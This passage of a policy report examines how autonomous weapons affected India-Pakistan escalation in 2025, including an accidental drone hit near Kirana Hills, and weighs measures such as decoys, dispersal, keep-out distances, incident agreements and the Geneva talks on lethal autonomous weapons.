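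That afternoon Pakistan's head of military operations called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. Indian time. President Trump announced the agreement first and took credit for it, but India insists the two armies settled it themselves. Sareen describes Indian operations as "paused", without a formal ceasefire.

### The hit on Kirana Hills

For more than a year India denied targeting Kirana Hills, near Pakistan's large air base at Sargodha. Pakistan tested parts of its first bomb design in the hills in the 1980s, and outside analysts think it may still store weapons nearby. In August 2026 Chauhan, by then retired, said that an Indian loitering munition had come down on the hills after running low on fuel. It was one of many that India had sent to look for radars around Sargodha before striking the air bases, and it had found none, according to The New Indian Express'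 *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak’s Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026).

According to the summary in The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026), Chauhan said only that this "may have" happened. NDTV's *Low On Fuel, Indian Drone Inadvertently Hit Pak's Kirana Hills Nuke Facility* (2026) calls the weapon "likely" a Harop, so the type is an inference. Dhruv Katoch, a retired Indian general, accepts that India did not intend the hit but told IANS (*Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident*, 2026) that it was "very, very accurate[ly]" placed.

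If Chauhan is right, a weapon able to pick its own targets struck a site linked to nuclear weapons without anyone ordering it to. It hit the hill because it ran out of fuel there, not because its software mistook the hill for a radar, so no test of target recognition would have caught the problem. It is also unclear whether an operator was still watching through the camera.

How alarming such a hit looks depends on whether other nuclear sites are hit too. Suppose Pakistan's leaders think there is a 2% chance that a disarming strike has begun, and expect a hit on a nuclear site in 90% of disarming strikes and, by accident, in 10% of conventional campaigns. One hit would then raise their estimate to about 16%. If they can also see that every other nuclear site is untouched, the estimate should fall well below 2%, because a real disarming strike would be very unlikely to hit only one site. But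 they need working sensors and communications to see that, and India was attacking radars at the time.

Pakistan kept quiet about the hit (Daily Pakistan's *India denied knowing about Pakistan's Nuclear Facility at Kirana Hills* (2026)). Its silence suggests that its leaders were not badly frightened or did not want to draw attention to the site. India's former army chief, V. P. Malik, nevertheless warned that controlling escalation could be harder in future (Business Today's *'Kirana Hills strike was inadvertent'* (2026)).

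Katoch also thinks the hit made the United States take the conflict seriously. The timing is hard to check because nobody has published the hour of the impact. Vice President Vance called India's prime minister late on May 9, before missiles struck Nur Khan, so Washington was already worried.

### Did autonomy raise the pressure to strike first?

Between the air battle of May 7 and the missile strikes of May 10, drones let both governments hit back, and tell their voters so, without risking a pilot. A captured pilot is much more likely to escalate a crisis than a captured drone. In February 2019, Pakistan captured an Indian pilot after an air battle, and India reportedly threatened to fire missiles if Pakistan harmed him.

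Those extra steps did not keep the fighting limited for long. Within three days of India's first strikes, missiles were landing on air bases. The attacks on radars were also ambiguous, since a disarming strike would probably begin the same way. Modern Diplomacy's *Drone Swarms and the Risk of Escalation in South Asia* (2025) gives drone swarms a major role in the escalation but acknowledges that they are still semi-autonomous. Sareen, by contrast, credits India's AI-enhanced systems with helping to avoid uncontrolled escalation. He shows that India used such systems, but the fighting might have ended just as quickly without them, because of American pressure or fear.

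Policies that people wrote explain more of the pressure. Khan and colleagues describe Pakistan's conventional strategy as "Quid-Pro-Quo-Plus", which means answering an attack with somewhat more than it received. According to The Week's summary of Chauhan's remarks, India wanted to deliver the final strike, and had cleared Sargodha for further attacks even after Pakistan asked for talks. As with the opposing swarms, if each side answers with a little more than it received, the exchange keeps growing, and if both insist on the last blow, it has no natural end. Software would make the rounds faster, but people decided on nearly all of them in May 2025.

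On this evidence, autonomy added very little to either side's incentive to strike first. India did not use autonomous weapons to hunt nuclear launchers, as far as anyone knows, and Pakistan had none suited to the task. Autonomy probably did make limited retaliation easier, and if leaders find it easier to start a small conflict, they will have more chances to lose control of one. Kirana Hills is the exception, and it should worry both governments because it was an accident that nobody had planned for, in the first conflict in which India used such munitions on a large scale.

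### After the ceasefire

No comparable exchange of strikes appears to have followed by early December 2026. After the May 2025 strikes, India's government said it would treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war. In November 2025 a car bomb killed more than ten people near Delhi's Red Fort, but India did not attack Pakistan. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that India uses some discretion in carrying out this threat.

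Both countries' forces have changed more than their doctrines have. In August 2025 Pakistan announced an Army Rocket Force for its conventional missiles. Keeping these missiles apart from the nuclear ones could reduce entanglement on the ground, but India still could not tell whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. That November, a constitutional amendment put Pakistan's army chief in charge of all the armed forces and created a post for an army officer to command the nuclear forces. Pakistan may now decide faster, with fewer people able to object.

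APLN's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* describes a Pakistani air force exercise in February 2026 that combined crewed aircraft with strike drones and loitering munitions. The Week's *Pakistan's 'Divine Strike' at Sir Creek* (2026) reports that Pakistani commandos near the disputed inlet of Sir Creek have received Turkish attack drones, and that India is adding radars and electronic jammers there. Pakistan responded to remarks by India's defence minister in October by warning that it would answer any attack forcefully (The Express Tribune's *Pakistan condemns Indian defence minister's remarks threatening military aggression* (2026)).

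### How each side's writers see it

Masood and Baig, who work at a think tank in Islamabad, reach a conclusion close to the claim this report tests. They argue that autonomy in precision munitions, drones, warning aircraft, missile defence, submarines and anti-satellite weapons, combined with preemptive counterforce, will make crises more dangerous. Like Horowitz, they expect the fear of a fast defeat to push states towards pre-delegation and launch on warning. In South Asia, Pakistan's belief that India plans to preempt is enough to cause this, even if India has no such plan.

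Their evidence about India is weaker. They write that India has already shifted to a preemptive counterforce doctrine, but Clary and Narang write only that India "may be developing options". They concede that a South Asian war involving AI was unlikely in 2023 because India's weapons were at an early stage.

Khan and colleagues interpret the strikes of May 2025 as counterforce. The disagreement is partly about the word, which they use for attacks on any military assets, including Pakistan's own rocket attacks. Neither country clearly attacked nuclear forces on purpose, which is the narrower meaning of counterforce. CISS's *Crisis by confusion* makes a better Pakistani argument, warning that Pakistan cannot safely assume that a BrahMos in flight carries a conventional warhead, though it admits that there is no public evidence of a nuclear-armed BrahMos.

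Indian writers consider a longer list of threats. Topychkanov (2020), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, observes that many of them dislike the phrase "South Asia" in this context because it leaves out China. Rana (2026), in *Pak pacts may fuel ‘overconfidence’*, reports that Chauhan has called Pakistan's proxy war a major concern and China a broader, long-term challenge. Nachiappan, in *India’s National Security Strategy*, attributes India's interest in AI and drones to the need to watch contested borders, protect networks and deter both neighbours. He accepts that the same technologies shorten decision times and bring new risks of escalation.

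The Indian writers are probably right about why India buys most of these weapons. Those reasons do little to reassure Pakistan, which has to plan for what the weapons can do. The Pakistani writers are right that Pakistan's fear of the weapons could be dangerous by itself, but they may add to that fear when they present prototypes as working weapons and possible doctrines as settled ones.

| Step | Finding | How certain |
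|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | India probably has some counterforce options. Pakistan threatens first use, mainly to stop an invasion | Fairly certain about Pakistan. India's plans for preemption are unknown |
| Geography | Missiles arrive in about six to nine minutes, too fast for a considered launch on warning | Very certain |
| Launchers on land | India could destroy some but would probably leave many | Fairly certain today, less so once India has more satellites |
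| Submarines | Pakistan's new submarines should make a disarming strike harder | Depends on whether they carry nuclear weapons |
| Warning | Pakistan may have lost a warning aircraft in 2025 and did not use nuclear weapons | The loss is plausible but unconfirmed |
| Missile defence and satellites | India's systems add little to a first strike so far | Fairly certain, but India is still building |
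| Speed and error | A loitering munition probably hit a nuclear-linked site by accident | Rests mainly on one retired general's account |
| Effect of autonomy | Little direct incentive to strike first; easier limited retaliation; a new source of accidents | Moderate, from one four-day conflict |

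## Measures that reduce the incentive to strike first

Governments can take most protective steps alone. Putting roofs over bombers, for example, makes a state safer whether or not its rival trusts it. Limits on how states use their weapons depend heavily on whether anyone can verify them, because a promise not to attack a rival's launchers works only if the rival believes it.

In the table, f is again the chance that an attacker finds a launcher, and k is the chance that it destroys a launcher it has found. S is a state's losses if it waits and the enemy strikes, and p is the state's estimate of the chance that the enemy will strike.

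| Measure | What it changes | Main cost | Can a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roofs, nets and jammers at nuclear bases | Lowers k | Money | Yes, from satellite images |
| Decoys | Waste the attacker's munitions | Convincing ones are expensive | No, by design |
| Routine dispersal of launchers | Lowers f | Wear, accidents, looser control | Partly |
| Separate nuclear sensors and links | Fewer conventional attacks that raise p | Billions of dollars for duplicate systems | Partly |
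| No autonomous attacks on nuclear forces | Lowers the other side's S and p | One option for disarming an enemy | Only after an attack |
| Keep-out distances | More time to check an alarm | Close surveillance of the rival | Well in space, badly under water |
| Human approval for strikes on dual-use targets | Fewer mistaken strikes | Delay, and a radio link that can fail | Only from records |
| Incident agreements | Lowers p after an accident | Very little | Yes, by using them |

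### Roofs, decoys and deception

A shelter that could not withstand a nuclear warhead can still stop a small drone. Such a drone carries at most a few kilograms of explosive, so a steel roof, or even netting, can make it explode well away from a bomber's fuel tanks. Guns and jammers can stop other drones before they reach the shelter.

Decoys can protect launchers that have no roof. Suppose the attacker has 40 munitions for the stronger strike on the 40 launchers, in which f and k are both 0.9. The defender adds three decoys for each launcher, and the attacker can't tell them from real launchers. The attacker finds 144 of the 160 objects but can fire at only 40. On average 31 launchers survive instead of 7.6, and the attacker's threshold for striking first rises from 0.54 to 0.96.

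The attacker could restore its old odds with 104 more munitions. Since the defender bought 120 decoys, it spends less than the attacker only if a decoy costs somewhat less than a munition. Decoys could easily meet that condition when the munition was a nuclear warhead or a million-dollar cruise missile. Some attack drones now cost only a few thousand dollars, and a decoy that can drive and resembles the real target on both camera and radar may cost more.

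RAND researcher Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help the hider more than the seeker. The hider can use AI to move its decoys convincingly, generate fake radio traffic and feed false data to enemy sensors. Geist calls a system built for this purpose a fog-of-war machine. Predictions that AI will expose every launcher tend to assume that only the seeker gets better software. Better software also cannot recover information that the seeker's sensors never recorded.

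The hider also has the advantage of knowing which launchers are real, so it can test its decoys against recognition programs, while the attacker may not learn that its program was wrong until after it has struck.

Lieber and Press expect the seeker to win most of the time because it is usually richer. Geist's argument is stronger for a large country whose launchers have already scattered than for North Korea, where an enemy may be able to watch the tunnel entrances and follow each launcher as it leaves.

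Decoys can also encourage a first strike if the rival doesn't know they exist. If it mistakes 40 decoys for the 40 real launchers, it will believe it can destroy them all and may strike. To deter an attack, a state has to let its rival know that it has decoys without revealing which launchers are fake.

### When dispersal looks like preparation

Dispersing launchers protects them, but a state about to attack would disperse them too. Suppose a government would disperse its launchers before 90% of its attacks, and also in 30% of crises in which it planned no attack. A rival that put the chance of attack at 30% would raise its estimate to 56% after seeing the launchers disperse.

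That is dangerous mainly during the hours the launchers take to move. If the rival could carry out the stronger strike while the launchers are still near their garrisons, its threshold is 54%, so 56% is just enough for it to strike. Once the launchers have scattered and only the weaker strike is possible, the threshold is 92% and the rival should wait.

Dispersing launchers early helps because a rival that initially puts the chance of an attack at 10% instead of 30% raises its estimate only to 25% when it sees them leave, well below either threshold. This supports Kent's view that putting forces on alert early in a crisis can be stabilising, but it might not work in Korea, where even early dispersal could set off Kill Chain.

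A state can also make dispersal routine. If it dispersed in 80% of the crises in which it planned no attack, the same rival's estimate that an attack was coming would rise from 30% to only 33%. Better still, the state could keep some launchers in the field all the time. If ten of the 40 were always out, and the rival could destroy everything in garrison but only a fifth of those ten, eight launchers would survive on average. That would keep the rival's threshold at about 0.57 without any last-minute dispersal.

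Peacetime patrols by mobile missile launchers put nuclear weapons on public roads, where lorries crash and thieves or rebels might reach them. Crews in the field may also lose contact with their commanders, which adds to the pressure to give them launch authority in advance. Regular patrols also let the enemy learn the launchers' routines.

### Separate sensors for nuclear war

Acton's worry about entanglement also suggests giving nuclear and conventional forces separate satellites, so that an enemy trying to weaken conventional forces would have no reason to attack the satellites that nuclear forces depend on. The United States has started to do this for communications. In 2025 it gave Boeing a $2.8 billion contract for satellites to carry nuclear orders, and it plans separate ones for ordinary military messages. Warning satellites are harder to separate, because a sensor that detects the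 heat of a nuclear-armed missile also detects the heat of a conventional one.

Separating nuclear sensors from conventional ones would make false alarms rarer but more frightening. In the earlier example, a government that lost a sensor in a crisis raised its estimate of an attack from 10% to 50%, because sensors also failed 10% of the time for innocent reasons. If a purely nuclear sensor failed for innocent reasons only 1% of the time, losing it would raise the estimate to 91%. An enemy planning a disarming strike would also know which satellites to hit. Separation is probably still worthwhile, since an enemy is much more likely to attack sensors for conventional reasons than as part of a disarming strike, but the separate system needs backups.

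### Limits on use

States could agree never to use autonomous weapons against nuclear weapons, their command posts, or the radars and satellites that warn of an attack. Altmann and Sauer considered such an agreement among the leading military powers, one that would also limit or rule out encounters between swarms. They thought no state able to build autonomous weapons was likely to accept it, because the loss of military capability would be too great.

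Navies would probably resist a rule that keeps opposing swarms apart, because a navy that has to keep its swarm away from the enemy's loses much of the reason for having one. A rule that covered only nuclear targets would be easier for some states to accept. A state with no plan to disarm its rival would give up little by agreeing not to attack the rival's early-warning radars. The United States would give up more, because its war plans include strikes on nuclear forces.

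The parties would also have to define which targets are off limits. Every January since 1992, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear facilities they have agreed not to attack, such as reactors and fuel plants. Neither is known to list its weapon stores, because that would show the other where to aim. Large radars and silos are easier to list, since rivals already know where they are.

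A rule protecting mobile nuclear launchers from autonomous weapons would have to specify which types of vehicle are off limits. A munition's software would have to recognise those types, and a state could protect its conventional missiles by making their launchers look nuclear. China's DF-26 can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so its launchers would not need to be disguised.

A ban on autonomous attack would also leave the same targets open to other weapons. Remote pilots flew the drones that wrecked Russian bombers, so such a ban would not have prohibited the raid. A state that loses its launchers is equally weakened whether a person or a program selected the targets. A promise not to attack nuclear forces with any conventional weapon would do far more for crisis stability, though it would be much harder to negotiate.

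Keep-out distances are a more modest measure. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers 5 kilometres in two minutes but takes two hours to cover 300. The satellite in the earlier example took just over eight minutes to reach a target 50 kilometres away. From 1,000 kilometres at the same speed, it would take almost three hours, long enough for the target's owner to ask questions and perhaps move the target.

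Distance rules suit high orbits best, because satellites there move slowly relative to their neighbours and both governments and companies can track them. They work less well in low orbit, where satellites on crossing paths constantly pass near each other. Under water, a navy that complains about a drone 40 kilometres from its submarine base reveals how well its sensors work. Distance rules also would not have stopped the lorries that carried Ukraine's drones to the airfields.

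A state could also require a person to approve every strike on a dual-use target, such as a radar that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. The munition would then need a working radio link, which makes it less useful against an enemy that can jam the link, and jamming is a main reason for using autonomous munitions. The person also needs information that the munition lacks. The Patriot crews of 2003 could have stopped the fatal shots but had little independent evidence that they should. A commander with an up-to-date map of nuclear sites could make a better decision.

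If the munition that hit Kirana Hills came down because it was low on fuel, as Chauhan says, approval would not have prevented the hit. Programming munitions to disarm themselves near known nuclear sites might have prevented it. India could adopt that rule now without Pakistan's agreement, and would benefit even if Pakistan never believed that India had done so.

### Recording who chose the target

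Inspectors can't tell whether a weapon is autonomous by looking at it. Altmann and Sauer point out that the difference may be a single checkbox on a screen. No state would let foreigners inspect its weapons' software, and even if one did, it could change the program back within minutes after they left.

One proposal is a treaty that would require human control over selecting and attacking targets, with compliance checked after an attack. Each state would install a recorder, called a "glass box", in every relevant weapon system to store all the sensor and control data that passes between the weapon and its operators. If another state suspected an illegal attack, it could demand the records. The accused state would hand them over in encrypted form to an international monitoring organisation, which would investigate whether a person had been in control.

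The accused state has a reason to alter the recording first. To guard against this, it could deposit a short digital fingerprint of each recording soon after the mission. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but any later change to the recording would produce a different fingerprint. Altmann and Sauer suggest that blockchain databases, which are hard to alter secretly, might help.

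A loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, so the record has to be kept at the control station, and jamming may stop any data from reaching it. A record can also show that an operator pressed a button, but not whether the operator had time to think. The most serious problem is that an inquiry takes weeks, while a leader who has just lost a radar may have only minutes to decide how to respond. The scheme is better suited to investigating an accident afterwards. After Kirana Hills, for example, records might have shown whether an operator was still watching through the munition's camera.

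### The Geneva talks

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. In 1995 its members banned blinding lasers but not lasers in general, an approach Altmann and Sauer cite as a model. But the members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

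A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Its *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) provisionally describes such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that the draft also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, according to a UN transcript, but only after heavy cuts. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) relays a *Washington Post* investigation which found that American and Russian diplomats had forced the removal of a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Chinese account of the same investigation, adds that they also removed the requirement that such weapons work predictably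 and reliably. Both delegations brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

In November the full membership met to decide what to do next. According to Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter on disarmament, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". By half past three in the morning on the last night, the text read "elaborate" instead and did not mention prohibitions or restrictions (Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

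The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft an "instrument". According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), governments will decide whether it is binding only after it is drafted. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward because consensus on a treaty mandate was impossible. He may be right that it was impossible, but Russia and the United States can each still block a binding text in 2028.

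| State | Position on a binding ban |
|---|---|
| United States | Against, for now. Prefers voluntary guidelines |
| Russia | Against. Says existing humanitarian law is enough |
| India | Against, for now. Supports the American preference for guidelines |
| Pakistan | In favour |
| China | In favour in principle, but only of a narrow ban |

Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reports that the American position hardened during 2026 and that Russia, India and Turkey support it. Pakistan has called for a ban since 2013 and proposed its own treaty in 2023 (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). In November 2026 it said the conference's decision "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Pakistan clearly has an interest in limiting a technology in which India is ahead.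 China said in 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but not their development, and the kind of weapon it would ban hardly exists.

Even a strong treaty from Geneva might do little for nuclear stability. The talks there concern humanitarian law, which mainly protects civilians and limits needless suffering. A missile launcher in an empty forest is a lawful target, and a munition that destroys it without hurting bystanders need not break those rules. Altmann and Sauer similarly object that voluntary codes of conduct would do nothing for strategic stability. The complete ban they prefer would cover munitions that hunt launchers by themselves, but it is the outcome Russia and the United States are least likely to accept.

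### Agreements between rivals

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House blames the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's build-up. The expiry ended both the cap of 1,550 deployed warheads per side and the ban on interfering with the satellites each side used to check the other's compliance.

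A 1971 accord requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other at once if they see signs of interference with their missile-warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. This directly addresses the case where one side loses a warning radar, although a government planning an attack would lie. China is not a party to the accord.

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, under which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules against dangerous manoeuvres and mock attacks on each other's ships and met every year to discuss what had gone wrong. It would give armed forces a forum for sharing information about where they deploy systems that use machine learning. If a drone fired at a radar by mistake, its owner would already have a channel and a practised routine for explaining the mistake.

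An agreement to report accidents involving autonomous weapons would cost little and would not require software inspections. It would not stop a deliberate strike, and a state might use it to pass off such a strike as a malfunction. Regular reporting is therefore more valuable than any single message, because a government that has reported small accidents honestly is easier to believe about a large one.

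China and the United States moved slightly in this direction in September 2026. After a summit in Washington, both governments agreed in writing to set up a channel for incidents involving AI and to speed up work on military crisis communications (Huizhong Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). An AI dialogue was to follow in November. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so it was still unsigned in September.

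The November exchange is much less well established. On November 20, after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Reports of the agreement are based on that interview. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work.

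*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that superintelligence, or "SI", "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This wording leaves a lot out. A loitering munition programmed to recognise lorries is not a superintelligence, and an army might not regard one drone attack on one launcher as a major action. The September channel counts as a commitment that others can check, and Bessent's remarks as a sign of what the two leaders might be willing to spell out later.

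### Why human control over launch is not enough

Nuclear states find it easiest to agree that people, not machines, must decide to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls this principle necessary but insufficient, partly because those states have not defined it or agreed on how to enforce it. Even perfect enforcement would not remove the danger from conventional attacks on nuclear forces.

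Suppose a leader expects to lose 80 after striking first and 100 after being struck, and puts the chance of an enemy attack at 10%. The threshold for striking first is 80%, so the leader waits. Then a conventional war begins, and enemy drones start destroying mobile launchers, which raises the expected loss from being struck to 130. The country also expects to lose 40 even if the war stays conventional. These changes lower the threshold to 44%. When a munition destroys a warning radar, the leader's estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack rises to 50%, so by the threshold rule the leader should now fire first. Doing so would not break the pledge, because a human made the decision and had full control over every warhead.

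Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, argued in September 2026 that the most serious risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe, rather than from AI with authority over nuclear weapons (Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*).

The Arms Control Association also warns that autonomous weapons could attack nuclear infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation, and it states that India launched such an attack in 2025. The warning is sound, but the evidence does not fully support the example, because Chauhan described an accident.

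The association suggests technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. It also wants nuclear states to give up plans for prompt retaliation. Giving up those plans would remove some of the pressure on the leader in the example to decide at once, but only if enough launchers could survive the wait. Protecting those launchers from drones would require the enemy to give up conventional attacks it may want to make, whereas a pledge about nuclear launch would require governments to give up something few of them wanted.
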